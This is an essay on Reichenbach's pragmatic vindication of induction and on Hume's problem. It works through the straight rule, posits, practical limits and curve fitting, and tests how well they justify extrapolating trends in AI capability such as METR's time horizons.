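# Reichenbach's pragmatic vindication of induction and the forecasting of novel technologies

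## The problem of induction and what a trend forecast assumes

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when people who have always found bread nourishing expect the next loaf to nourish them too. The problem of induction is how to justify such inferences. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its classic statement in 1739. Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953), a philosopher of science, conceded that nobody can prove induction reliable, but argued that it is still the best policy because it succeeds if any policy does. Forecasters who extend a past trend into the future use a very simple form of induction, and some do so for technologies that other people consider unprecedented.

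Forecasts of artificial intelligence are a current example. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made that January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Two more doublings would have given 20 hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than that by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that recent doublings had been faster and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, with a very wide margin of error, and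 Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative.

Part of the doubt about whether the trend will continue concerns the measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) describe as getting harder to make. Yet the past rate of growth looks fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The meaning of the rate is less clear, because Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) found the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

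Even a perfect record of past progress would end today, and people who accept the same record disagree about what comes next. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes a sizable share of computing budgets. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI is already speeding up AI research, and that systems able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. More measurements of the past would not by themselves settle this disagreement, for the reason Hume gave.

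### Hume's dilemma

Hume asked what reasoning leads from "every case so far has been like this" to "the next case will be like this". He argued that this step assumes uniformity, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He found only two kinds of argument that might support this assumption. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reads these as reasoning that does not depend on observation and reasoning from experience.

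Reasoning without observation can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. The next loaf of bread may poison the person who eats it, and next year's AI models may be no better than this year's. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses an urn to show what a deductive argument would need. If every black ball drawn so far has tasted of licorice, it does not follow that the remaining black balls do. It does follow if we add the premise that any two balls of the same colour have the same flavour, but that premise covers balls nobody has tasted. Cotra's extrapolation has the same structure. If the doubling time of 2019–2025 holds through 2026, the figure of just under 20 hours follows by arithmetic, so the only doubt is whether the doubling time will hold.

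The good record of extrapolation, and the even better record of science, cannot justify induction without circularity, because concluding from past successes that a method will keep succeeding is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Salmon compares this to a crystal gazer who looks into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable, and reports that it is and that the scientific method will soon start to fail.

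The philosopher Max Black denied that this circle is vicious. He pointed out that the argument "this rule has mostly worked, so it will work next time" uses the rule it recommends but does not include its conclusion among its premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports a further defence, that justification has to start somewhere. People can check memory only by relying on memory, and nobody thinks worse of memory for that. On this view, a basic practice deserves trust until someone produces a specific reason to doubt it. Salmon replies that a perverse rule can earn the same support. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far can reason that this policy has nearly always failed and will therefore succeed next time. For forecasting, the exception for specific doubts matters more than the dispute over circularity. A critic who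 calls a technology radically new claims to have a specific reason for doubt, which a general presumption in favour of induction does not answer.

A forecaster who claims only probability, as Cotra did by offering a range, still faces Hume's problem. Salmon explains why by distinguishing two meanings of "probable". If a probable forecast is one of a kind that mostly comes true, then calling a forecast probable is already a claim about unobserved cases and needs induction to support it. If a probable forecast is one that accepted rules support, its probability is easy to establish, but nothing follows about how often such forecasts come true. Decades earlier, the Austrian-American philosopher Herbert Feigl had made a related point in *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction* (1934), arguing that an observed fact can give a general assumption a definite probability only if one has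 already excluded rival assumptions. Giving an interval of 15 to 40 hours is more honest than giving a single number, but it rests on the same unproved assumption that the future will resemble the past.

Hume concluded that custom, not reason, leads people to infer the future from the past, but he never proposed that they stop. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepted that logic cannot prove induction valid and that experience cannot do so without circular reasoning. He thought the appeal to custom left open the important question of whether induction is a good habit, meaning one that is useful for actions directed at the future. To explain what would make induction useful in this way, he first had to define uniformity precisely.

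### Frequencies, limits and the straight rule

"The future resembles the past" is too loose a statement to reason with. Nature is uniform in some respects and irregular in others, as Salmon observes, and a principle strong enough to guarantee that induction succeeds is hard to believe. Reichenbach replaced the loose statement with one about proportions.

If m of the first n events in a series have a certain attribute, the relative frequency of the attribute at that stage is fₙ = m/n. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with nine coin tosses, for which the running proportion of heads is as follows.

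| Toss | Result | Proportion of heads so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/1 |
| 2 | heads | 2/2 |
| 3 | tails | 2/3 |
| 4 | tails | 2/4 |
| 5 | heads | 3/5 |
| 6 | tails | 3/6 |
| 7 | tails | 3/7 |
| 8 | tails | 3/8 |
| 9 | heads | 4/9 |

The limiting relative frequency is the value that such a proportion settles on if the series goes on without end. More exactly, the proportion has the limit p if, for every margin e greater than zero, there is some point N in the series such that fₙ lies within e of p for every n from N onwards. A proportion that only comes close to p now and then does not have the limit p.

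For example, a series might repeat one success and two failures forever: S F F S F F, and so on. The proportion of successes runs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5, 2/6, 3/7, and after n events it is never more than 2/(3n) away from 1/3. N can therefore be the 7th event for a margin of 0.1, and the 67th for a margin of 0.01. Since a suitable N exists for any margin, the limit is 1/3 by the definition.

Some series have no limit. Suppose one success comes first, then two failures, then four successes, then eight failures, with each run twice as long as the last. The proportion of successes is exactly 1/3 after every run of failures and climbs back towards 2/3 during every run of successes, so it never settles. An observer who has seen only the beginning of a series cannot tell by logic alone whether it has a limit, because any finite beginning is compatible with any limit and with none. The nine coin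 tosses could open a series in which heads eventually make up 99% of the total.

For Reichenbach, the assumption that the relevant frequencies have limits is the precise form of the old principle of uniformity. It is a substantial assumption about the world, and he did not claim to know that it is true. It covers Hume's example of bread that always nourishes, as the special case in which the frequency is 1, but it also covers a drug that helps 70% of patients over the long run.

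Reichenbach's rule of induction, called the straight rule, is to assume that the limiting relative frequency is within some small margin of the proportion observed so far, and to revise the estimate as more events come in. After six tosses of the coin the rule gives one half, and after eight it gives three eighths. Reichenbach intended it for cases where the observer has no prior knowledge of how probable the various limits are. Someone who draws a coin from a bag and knows that nine in ten of the coins in it are fair has information beyond the tosses.

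Other rules are easy to invent, and Salmon compares two with the straight rule. One ignores the observations and assigns equal chances to the possible outcomes. The other, the counterinductive rule, uses the proportion of observations in which the outcome did not occur, (n − m)/n. Suppose a die has shown a two in 10 of 40 throws. The straight rule gives 1/4 as the long-run frequency of twos, the equal-chances rule gives 1/6, and the counterinductive rule gives 3/4. Anyone who appeals to the 40 throws to decide among these answers has already chosen a rule, because the rule determines what the throws are evidence for. The choice therefore needs some other justification, and it helps to be clear about what sort of justification a rule can have.

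### Validation and vindication

Feigl, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, distinguished two sorts of justification, validation and vindication. We validate an inference by showing that it conforms to an accepted rule, and a rule by deriving it from other accepted rules or principles. We vindicate a rule by showing that adopting it is a good means to some end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*, he also applied the distinction to ethics, holding that we can validate a particular norm within a moral system but can only vindicate the system's highest principles.

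The distinction answers an objection that the philosopher P. F. Strawson raised in 1952. Strawson observed that we can ask whether a particular act is legal, but that it makes no sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole is legal. He thought it made no more sense to ask whether induction as a whole is justified. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, agrees that validation must stop at the basic rules, but argues that if justification stopped there too, the choice of basic rules would be arbitrary and nobody could fault a person who chose different ones. Adopting a rule is an act, however, and we can ask whether an act serves its purpose. Citizens can likewise ask whether living under their constitution keeps the peace, even though no higher statute can show that the constitution is legal.

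Feigl had prepared the ground for this in 1934, when he wrote that the principle of induction "is not a proposition at all" but a rule of procedure. A rule is neither true nor false, so its defender needs to give a reason for following it, not a proof that it is true. The rules of deductive logic are meant never to lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and logicians can prove that they never do, which is about as strong a reason for following them as there could be. Induction has no such guarantee, so a vindication of it has to show something weaker than that it will succeed.

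Ordinary practical justifications all draw on inductive evidence. Feigl (1961), in *On the Vindication of Induction*, gives the example of a prospector, whose search for gold is reasonable only if there is some evidence of gold in the area. A justification of induction itself would be circular if it relied on inductive evidence, so Feigl called it a limiting or degenerate case. Reichenbach tried to give a justification of this kind by proposing that induction will succeed if any method does.

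A vindication justifies a method only as a means to a particular end. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) makes a general version of this claim. It treats every logic, deductive or inductive, as a means to some cognitive end, so a person with no such ends would have no need to obey any logic. Forecasters clearly have ends, but it is less clear that they share Reichenbach's, which was to find the limits of frequencies.

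### Trend forecasts and radical novelty

A trend forecast extends a line or curve fitted to past measurements. For time horizons the curve is exponential. If the horizon today is h₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it will be h₀ × 2^(t/d). METR's earlier estimate of d was seven months, which would multiply the horizon by about 3.3 in a year and take a five-hour horizon to about 16 hours. METR also noted, based on six data points, that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. At those rates, a five-hour horizon would grow to between 26 and 80 hours in a year. The forecaster must choose which past period to estimate d from, and assumes that growth will stay exponential and that d will keep its value. Both are assumptions of uniformity in Hume's sense.

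Radical novelty is the claim that past cases give little or no guidance about a technology. This is much stronger than the claim that the future brings new things. The next AI model is new in the same sense as the next loaf of bread, as one more member of a series whose earlier members people have examined. Someone who asserts radical novelty denies that the series is a proper guide to its next members, perhaps because the coming systems will work differently or will change the process that produces them. A forecast that the curve will bend is a different claim, since it usually relies on some other past regularity.

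At the end of his 1934 paper, Feigl wrote that people confronted with a totally different universe would still try again and again to generalise from the known to the unknown. Only long and complete failure would make them give up, and giving up would itself be an induction. A new technology is a much smaller break, and people who distrust its trend line can still turn to other guidance, such as theory, expert judgement and the records of older technologies.

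Reichenbach framed his vindication for proportions in endlessly continued series. It is therefore an open question whether it still supports extending a short line of measurements when the thing measured may be radically new. Even if it does support the forecast, it may not justify acting on it, since governments, companies and individuals must commit money and accept risks before they know whether the line has held.

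## Reichenbach's argument that induction is the best policy if any policy works

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, argued that Hume "demanded too much" when he asked for a proof that inductive conclusions are true. Such a proof would justify induction, but something weaker might too. People who cannot know the future may still be able to show that one assumption about it is the best they can make.

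Reichenbach gives the example of a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a gravely ill patient, but knows that nothing else could. This is a good reason to operate, even though the operation may fail. The operation is necessary for recovery, but nobody knows whether it is sufficient. Like Feigl's prospector, the physician relies on past cases, so the example can only illustrate the form of the argument. Reichenbach had to show, without using induction, that induction is necessary for successful prediction, as the operation is for recovery.

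He also imagined a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea, where nobody can tell him whether there are any fish. Reichenbach's advice is to cast the net, because the man is certain to catch nothing if he doesn't try. The advice would be wrong if the man knew that the water was empty. Reichenbach thought that Hume had confused these two situations: induction would be unjustifiable if we knew that it would fail, but we only lack proof that it will succeed. The example assumes that a failed attempt does little harm, which is not true of every decision based on a forecast.

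A later example, from Reichenbach's *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, is closer to the way induction works. Magellan could find a passage through the Americas only by sailing along the coast until he came to one. A stretch of unbroken coast was no reason to give up the search, just as one wrong estimate is no reason to give up induction.

### The premises

Everyone knows what it is for a patient to recover, but "foreseeing the future" is too vague a goal for a proof. Reichenbach therefore defined the aim of induction as finding series of events whose frequencies have limits. He saw this as a widening of the usual aim, since it takes in statistical laws as well as exceptionless ones. With this definition, the argument has four premises:

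1. To predict is to find the limits of relative frequencies.
2. In any given series, the frequency either has a limit or does not.
3. If it has a limit, anyone who keeps applying the straight rule will find it.
4. If it has no limit, no method will find one.

It follows that if any method can find the limit, the straight rule can.

Premise 2 is a truth of logic, and premise 3 follows from the definition of a limit. If a series has the limit p, then for any margin e the observed proportion fₙ stays within e of p from some point N onwards. The straight rule's estimate is fₙ, so every estimate from N onwards lies within e of p, which is all that finding the limit requires.

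The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an extra step that extends the result to proportions not yet observed. Once the present proportion and all later ones lie within e/2 of p, they lie within e of one another. Anyone who then predicts that the proportion will stay within e of its present value will be right. In the repeating series S F F S F F ..., where the proportion of S has the limit 1/3, this condition is met from the 14th event onward when e is 0.1.

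Not every rule passes this test. Reichenbach imagined a man who always adds a fixed amount to the observed proportion. If he adds 0.1, his estimates for the same series will settle near 0.43 and never reach the limit. Estimates from the counterinductive rule settle on 1 − p, here 2/3, so that rule finds the limit only when p is one half. Rules that add a correction which shrinks to zero also pass. Reichenbach acknowledged this and claimed only that a person who wants to find limits must use some member of this family. He preferred the straight rule because an arbitrary correction might delay convergence.

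The proof of premise 3 is short because the premise is nearly a tautology. A series has the limit p when its observed proportions eventually stay close to p, and the straight rule uses those proportions as its estimates. Reichenbach regarded the premise's near-tautology as a merit, because a factual premise about the world would itself have needed inductive support, which would have made the argument circular. An inductive conclusion goes beyond the observations, but the proof that induction is the best method relies only on logic and definitions.

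Premise 4 is similarly trivial because nobody can find what does not exist. A more serious doubt is that a world without limits might still be predictable in some other way, in which case premise 1 would define prediction too narrowly. Reichenbach replied that not every series needs a limit, as long as we can describe the irregular ones using series that have limits. He called series that can be described this way reducible.

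The series described earlier, in which each run of successes or failures is twice as long as the last, shows how this can happen. The overall proportion of successes never settles, but the result changes only nine times in the first 1,000 events, and changes become ever rarer. The proportion of successes approaches 1 among events that directly follow a success and 0 among events that directly follow a failure. A person who applied the straight rule to each of these two groups would learn to expect the last result to repeat, and would nearly always be right.

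### Salmon's table

Many accounts of the argument replace the limit of a particular series with the uniformity of nature in general. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, gives a version in which nature is either uniform or not, induction succeeds if it is, and no method succeeds if it is not. Salmon presented this reasoning as a choice between methods without knowing the state of the world. The table below follows the version in Schurz (2021), in *Reichenbach’s best alternative account to the problem of induction*, where a question mark indicates the doubtful cell.

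| Method | Nature is uniform | Nature is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Success | Failure |
| Any other method | Success or failure | Failure [?] |

If the table is right, a person who chooses induction does at least as well as anyone else in both columns, and better than some in the first. The choice requires no view about how likely each column is, which is important because, given Hume's argument, nobody is entitled to such a view.

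Whether the entry in the doubtful cell is correct depends on what counts as success. If success means finding the limit of a frequency, the entry is correct, because every method fails where there is no limit. If it means predicting events, the entry needs further argument, since a clairvoyant might foresee each event in a series that has no limit. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, considers premise 4 simply false on the second reading.

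Another complaint, which Shaffer takes from Salmon, is that uniformity comes in degrees, so two columns are too few. Shaffer replaces the columns with a scale from 0 to 1 and still reaches Reichenbach's conclusion. The complaint has little force against the original argument anyway, because a single series either has a limit or does not.

Even a correct table would not show that induction is the only good method. As Briesen reads him, Reichenbach claimed only that induction is the one method we can prove to be optimal. Some other method might be just as good without anyone being able to prove it.

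### Posits

The proof concerns a procedure repeated without end, but people have to act on the estimate they have now. Briesen imagines that 800 of 1,000 people who ate death cap mushrooms died, so the straight rule puts the long-run frequency of death at 0.8. The proof does not show that 1,000 cases are enough to bring the observed proportion near the limit, so Reichenbach had to explain in what sense anyone may assert that estimate.

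Reichenbach called the estimate of 0.8 a posit, a statement that we treat as true for a wager. People who back a horse stake money as if it will win, but they do not claim to know that it will. A posit is appraised if we know its probability, which Reichenbach called its weight. Someone who bets that a fair die will not show a one makes an appraised posit with a weight of 5/6. A posit is blind if we do not know its weight, and the estimate of 0.8 is blind. Reichenbach wrote that we know it is our best wager, but we do not know how good it is, and it may be rather bad.

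Reichenbach justified making a blind posit on the ground that it belongs to a procedure that can correct it. Someone who adopts the present proportion acts as if the series had already reached the point after which its proportions stay close to the limit. That may be wrong, but later observations will replace the estimate, and if there is a limit, then after a finite number of corrections the estimates will stay within any chosen margin of it.

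With further information we can turn a blind posit into an appraised one. In Reichenbach's example, the proportions of white balls in three urns are 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. Someone picks an urn without knowing which it is, draws four balls from it, replacing each before the next draw, and gets three white balls. The straight rule posits that 3/4 of the urn's balls are white. If we also know that each urn was equally likely to be picked, we can calculate how good that posit is.

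| Proportion of white balls in the urn | Chance of three white balls in four draws | Probability of this urn after the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/64 | 3/46 |
| 2/4 | 16/64 | 16/46 |
| 3/4 | 27/64 | 27/46 |

The posit of 3/4 has a weight of 27/46, or about 0.59, and remains the best of the three. Now suppose there are twenty urns, and that the proportion of white balls is 1/4 in nineteen of them and 3/4 in the other. The same four draws then give the posit of 3/4 a weight of only 9/28, or about 0.32, so it is better to posit 1/4 and attribute the three white balls to chance. Reichenbach thus allowed wider knowledge to override a direct application of the straight rule.

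These calculations rely on knowing what the urns contain and how likely a person is to pick each one. Outside games of chance, such knowledge comes from further observations of frequencies, and so from further posits. We can appraise those posits only by relying on still others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reichenbach describes the result as a hierarchy with blind posits at the top, and adds that he never made clear how the levels combine.

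Science consists of many inductions linked in this way, and Reichenbach concluded that the whole system of knowledge is a blind posit. The weights at the lower levels are only as good as the unappraised posits above them, so even the simplest expectations of daily life are uncertain. Reichenbach observed that we wager our lives that the sun will rise tomorrow, that food will nourish us and that our feet will carry us. He thought people's confidence in such things was unjustified but harmless, because it leads them to act just as they would if they understood that they were wagering.

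### The practical limit

People observe only finite series, and rather short ones. A frequency may have a limit but settle too late for anyone to see. To observers, such a series would look the same as one without a limit, and their inductions about it would keep failing.

Reichenbach raised this difficulty himself and replied that he was concerned with practical limits. A series has a practical limit if its frequency settles within a span that human beings can observe, even if it drifts away later, when nobody is there to record it. If a treatment helps about 70% of patients for as long as doctors use it, then 70% is its practical limit, whatever would have happened in an endless series of further patients. Reichenbach compared the infinite series in his theory to the lines without width in geometry, which nobody can draw but which make the reasoning simpler.

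Reichenbach held that the argument works equally well for practical limits. If a series has one, people who follow the straight rule will find it within the observable span. If it has none, because it settles too late or never, they will fail. But the argument already allowed for failure, and it is still reasonable to try as long as nobody knows that the series has no practical limit.

Nevertheless, the change makes speed matter, because a method that reaches the limit sooner gives more useful predictions in a series that ends. In an endless series, it makes no difference whether a method takes a hundred events or a million to get there. Schurz points out that Reichenbach did not rule out methods that reach the limit sooner than the straight rule.

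### Three aims

Schurz thinks much of the trouble arises because Reichenbach moved between three aims without clearly separating them. All three appear in *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

In some passages, Reichenbach's aim is to predict events, or how often they will occur in a limited period. He wrote that we are interested only in finite series, since these cover everything the human race could observe, and that we want to know the limit before the series is complete. Most people have this aim when they make a forecast, and it is where the doubtful cell of Salmon's table is most open to challenge.

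To make the aim of predicting the future precise, Reichenbach restated it in the chapter on the justification of induction as the aim of finding the limits of frequencies. Schurz objects that this replaced the aim with a different one. Someone who knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run knows the limit exactly, but will do no better than chance in calling the next toss. Even a forecast of five heads in the next ten tosses will typically miss the actual proportion by about 0.16. Premises 3 and 4 are secure only if the aim is to find the limit of a frequency, which is different from predicting what happens next.

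Elsewhere, Reichenbach's aim is to judge predictors. He proposed that if a soothsayer claims to do better than science, we should count the soothsayer's successes and continue the consultations only if the success rate is high. This applies induction to the record of a method instead of to events. It led him to concede that the straight rule may not be the best way to approach a limit, though it can help us find better ways. Schurz thinks this was the most promising of the three ideas, but that Reichenbach left it unfinished because he never showed that someone who chose predictors by their records would predict as well as the best predictor.

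The argument establishes its conclusion for the aim of finding limits, but that conclusion is modest. Reichenbach called a world predictable if it is orderly enough to contain series with limits, and did not claim that ours is. He offered only a vindication of induction and gave no reason to think any particular forecast probable, since a blind posit has no known weight. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, complained that the argument is therefore compatible with the deepest scepticism about whether inductive conclusions are true.

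The argument also provides no way to tell when an estimate is close to the limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach acknowledged that nothing follows about the speed of convergence without further assumptions. For example, a series might begin with 1,000 successes and then contain only failures. After the first 1,000 events, the straight rule gives an estimate of 1, while the true limit is 0. The estimate does not come within 0.1 of the limit until the 10,000th event, and someone who had seen only the first 1,000 could not have known how many more it would take.

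## Applying Reichenbach's rule to a trend line

Reichenbach's argument concerns events that either happen or don't, and the proportion that happen always lies between 0 and 1. A technology forecast usually concerns a quantity that grows. If METR's time horizons keep doubling, for example, they never settle on a value, and the average of all the horizons measured so far keeps rising too. A forecaster who wants to use Reichenbach's argument must first find something in the trend that might have a limit, such as the rate of growth or the share of past extrapolations that came out right.

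### Average growth as the limit

If a quantity has the values x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, its growth in each period, counted in doublings, is gₜ = log₂(xₜ/xₜ₋₁). A quantity that quadruples in a year has grown by two doublings, and one that gains 41% has grown by half a doubling. Applied to growth, Reichenbach's rule is to use the average to date as the estimate of the limit of average growth, and to revise the estimate as new measurements come in.

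Premise 3 still holds after this change. A proportion is itself an average, in which each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. The proof requires only that the estimate at each stage be the number whose limit the forecaster wants, and this is also true of other averages. If average growth has a limit, anyone who keeps applying the translated rule will find it.

When we add up the growth of successive periods, the values in between cancel, and the average comes to log₂(xₙ/x₀)/n. This average depends only on the first and last measurements, so an error in either directly affects the forecast. Forecasters usually fit a line to all the points instead. Its slope approaches the same limit, so the fitted line belongs to the family of rules Reichenbach considered acceptable.

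As with a fair coin, finding the limit is not enough to predict what happens next, and *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* points out that the straight rule does not refer to the next event. Suppose that growth alternates between years with no doublings and years with four. The average approaches two doublings a year, so the forecaster expects the quantity to quadruple every year. But each year it either stays the same or grows sixteenfold, so every forecast is wrong by a factor of four. Someone who averaged the odd and even years separately would get every forecast right, but would first have to notice the alternation.

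### The same numbers on different scales

Suppose four yearly measurements of a technology are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Growth has averaged one doubling a year, so a forecaster using the translated rule predicts 16 for the fifth. Another forecaster might average the amounts added each year (1, 2 and 4), get 7/3, and predict about 10.3. Both use the same data and take the average so far as the limit, but one measures growth in multiples and the other in amounts. Their forecasts for ten years after the last measurement are 8,192 and about 31.

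Changing the units from hours to minutes is harmless because it multiplies the data and both forecasts by 60. Problems arise when a change stretches one part of a scale more than another. If the second forecaster averaged the yearly increases in the square root of the quantity, the prediction would be 11.8. If the four numbers are tasks completed per hour, the time per task has fallen from 60 minutes to 7.5, an average of 17.5 minutes a year. Extending that trend gives an impossible forecast of minus 10 minutes per task next year.

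A scale can be ruled out if it gives an impossible forecast, but most scales give possible ones. On METR's tasks, each time the share of tasks that models complete rises by a given amount, their time horizon grows by roughly the same factor. The same models therefore show steady progress in the share of tasks completed and exponential growth in time horizon.

More data would eventually show which forecaster's method works better. If the quantity keeps doubling, the average amount added has no limit, and the second forecaster's predictions fall short by 35% at first and by nearly half later. If the quantity instead starts to gain a constant amount each year, the average amount added has a limit that gives good forecasts, while the average number of doublings falls towards zero. After four measurements, Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer either forecaster, because it shows only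 that each will find the limit of the average they use, if that limit exists.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more general form of this problem. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but every one has also been "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the observations but lead to conflicting predictions, so a rule for projecting past regularities needs a way to choose which descriptions to project.

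*On Vindicating Induction* defends Reichenbach's rule with a criterion of linguistic invariance, which forbids a rule to give different answers when only the language changes. It argues that rival rules lead to contradictions, while Reichenbach's does not if we suitably restrict the predicates. That defence covers inferences from observed frequencies to their limits. Counting heads requires no choice of scale once people agree on what counts as heads, but averaging growth does. The translated rule therefore fails the criterion unless the forecaster can give a reason for preferring one scale.

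### Reichenbach on drawing curves

In the later sections of *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach discussed a physicist who has measured several points and wants to draw a curve through them. Countless curves would fit, and the physicist chooses the simplest. Reichenbach distinguished two kinds of simplicity. Preferring the metric system to yards and inches is a matter of convenience, which he called descriptive simplicity, because either system can state exactly the same facts. A smooth curve and one that swings wildly between the same points lead to different predictions, so a preference for the smooth curve, which he called a matter of inductive simplicity, needs a justification.

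Reichenbach justified the smooth curve in two steps. First, the physicist joins the points with straight lines and redraws them as new measurements come in. If the points follow a law, the chain of lines will approach it as the points get closer together, much as the straight rule approaches a limit. Second, physicists look for continuous laws of velocity and acceleration as well as position, but the slope of the chain jumps wherever two lines meet. A smooth curve avoids these jumps, so Reichenbach treated it as the result of applying the same procedure to the quantity, its slope, and the slope of its slope.

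This excludes the wildly swinging curve but leaves many smooth ones. Reichenbach thought the choice among them hardly mattered, because they nearly agree between the measured points. For example, measurements of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at years 0 to 3 fit both the exponential curve 2ᵗ and the cubic curve (t³ + 5t + 6)/6. The two curves stay within 2% of each other from year 0 to year 3, but they separate after that.

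| Year | Exponential curve | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 42 |
| 8 | 256 | 93 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 |

Reichenbach considered this objection and replied that measured points alone do not justify extending a curve by "any considerable length". A physicist who has only the points must admit to not knowing where the curve goes far beyond them. The same limit applies to trend forecasters, though Reichenbach did not specify what length is considerable. Cotra's forecast extended a record of about seven years by one year, which may be short enough, but extending the same record by another seven would be much harder to defend.

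The restriction follows from how the justification works. The chain of lines approaches the true curve because the physicist can take more measurements between the existing ones. Forecasters can't do this for the future, which always lies beyond the last point. Each new measurement moves the end of the line, but they still have to extrapolate from there.

Reichenbach did accept long extrapolations when facts of another kind supported them. Physicists sometimes know the form of a curve before they take any measurements, and use the measurements only to fix its constants. Reichenbach thought Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight was warranted because it fitted smoothly among a wide body of observations connecting gravity with accelerated motion. Irregularities in the orbit of Mercury would not have been enough on their own. By this standard, someone who extends an exponential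 AI trend for many years needs evidence from outside the trend, for example about how performance depends on computing power and how much computing power companies will build.

A forecaster might still prefer the exponential curve to the cubic because it is simpler, with two adjustable numbers instead of four. Reichenbach's argument supports choosing a smooth curve, but both curves are smooth, so it gives no reason to prefer the exponential. Philosophers have not agreed on whether other kinds of simplicity are a guide to truth. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, still treats as open the question of whether believing the simpler of two hypotheses is rational when other things are equal.

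### Growth that stops

Exponential growth in a technology presumably has to end, if only because materials and energy are finite. Suppose the quantity starts at x₀ and can never exceed a ceiling K. Its average growth over n periods is then at most log₂(K/x₀)/n doublings per period, which shrinks to zero as n increases. The limit of average growth is therefore zero, however fast the quantity grew at first.

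Suppose a technology doubles every year for ten years and then stops improving for good. At the end of year 10, its average growth is one doubling a year, so the translated rule predicts another doubling. At the end of year 20, the average is still half a doubling a year, so the rule predicts growth of 41%. The estimate does not come within 0.1 of the limit, which is zero, until year 100. The rule eventually finds the limit, as Reichenbach argued it would, but its forecasts for years 11 to 20 are too high to count as successful.

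Knowing the limit from the start would not have helped either. Someone who knew in year 0 that average growth would tend to zero, and so predicted no growth, would have been wrong ten years in a row. Someone who used the translated rule would have been right every year from year 2 to year 10, even though the estimate was further from the limit in those years than at any later time. Nor could anyone have inferred from the limit whether growth would stop, since the limit is also zero for a quantity that gains the same amount every year forever.

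Reichenbach's notion of a practical limit partly solves the problem. During the ten years of doubling, average growth is steady for long enough to observe, so it has a practical limit of one doubling a year, and the rule gives this value at once. At the end of year 10, however, the forecaster needs to know whether year 11 will belong to the same stretch of growth. The argument for practical limits does not answer that question, which is the one people disagree about when they argue about a trend.

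A change of pace causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months for five years and then starts to double every four months. One year after the change, average growth over the whole record is about 1.9 doublings a year, so the rule predicts growth by a factor of 3.8 over the next year. If the new pace continues, the actual factor will be 8. A forecaster who discards the early years will adapt sooner but will also overreact to brief changes, and the rule doesn't specify how much of the past to keep.

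Evidence from other series may help. In Reichenbach's example, chemists had melted almost every substance by heating it, but had never melted carbon. From the record for carbon alone, they would have concluded that it never melts. They instead concluded from the other substances that carbon would melt at a temperature they could not yet reach. Reichenbach called this a cross-induction and regarded it as one induction overriding another. By the same reasoning, someone who has seen growth level off in many older technologies can expect it to level off in a new one, even if the new trend line is still straight.

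The comparison gives a reason to expect growth to end but may not help much in predicting when. Reichenbach believed that combining inductions in this way would make estimates converge faster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lewis Creary objected that he could find no interpretation of this claim that follows from Reichenbach's premises.

### Counting hits and misses

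The second translation applies the straight rule to the forecasts themselves. Before each measurement, the forecaster extends the line to predict it and sets a margin of error. The forecast is a hit if the measurement falls within the margin and a miss otherwise. Hits and misses are the kind of events Reichenbach had in mind, so the straight rule applies to their proportion unchanged. He also treated predictions as events when he answered critics who imagined a clairvoyant in a world where no frequency has a limit. He replied that if the clairvoyant's predictions were reliable, the record of their successes would itself be a series with a limit.

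This count can distinguish the two forecasters who disagreed about the series 1, 2, 4, 8. With a margin of 20%, the one who averages doublings has two hits, having predicted 4 from the first two measurements and 8 from the first three. The one who averages amounts would have predicted 3 and then 5.5, which are 25% and 31% too low, so both are misses. With a margin of 40%, however, both forecasters would have two hits.

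Two trials are also very little evidence. The straight rule takes the first forecaster's long-run proportion of hits to be 1, but this is a blind posit. A forecaster who expected the quantity to double until it reached 8 and then stop would have the same two hits. The cubic curve has no record, because fitting it takes all four measurements.

Longer forecasts leave even fewer trials. The hits of three-year forecasts form a different series from the hits of one-year forecasts, and a seven-year record contains at most two non-overlapping three-year stretches. A forecaster can get more trials by pooling trend lines from many technologies, but must then decide which technologies are similar enough to include. Reichenbach advised making such choices by using the narrowest class of cases that has adequate statistics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this advice no help.

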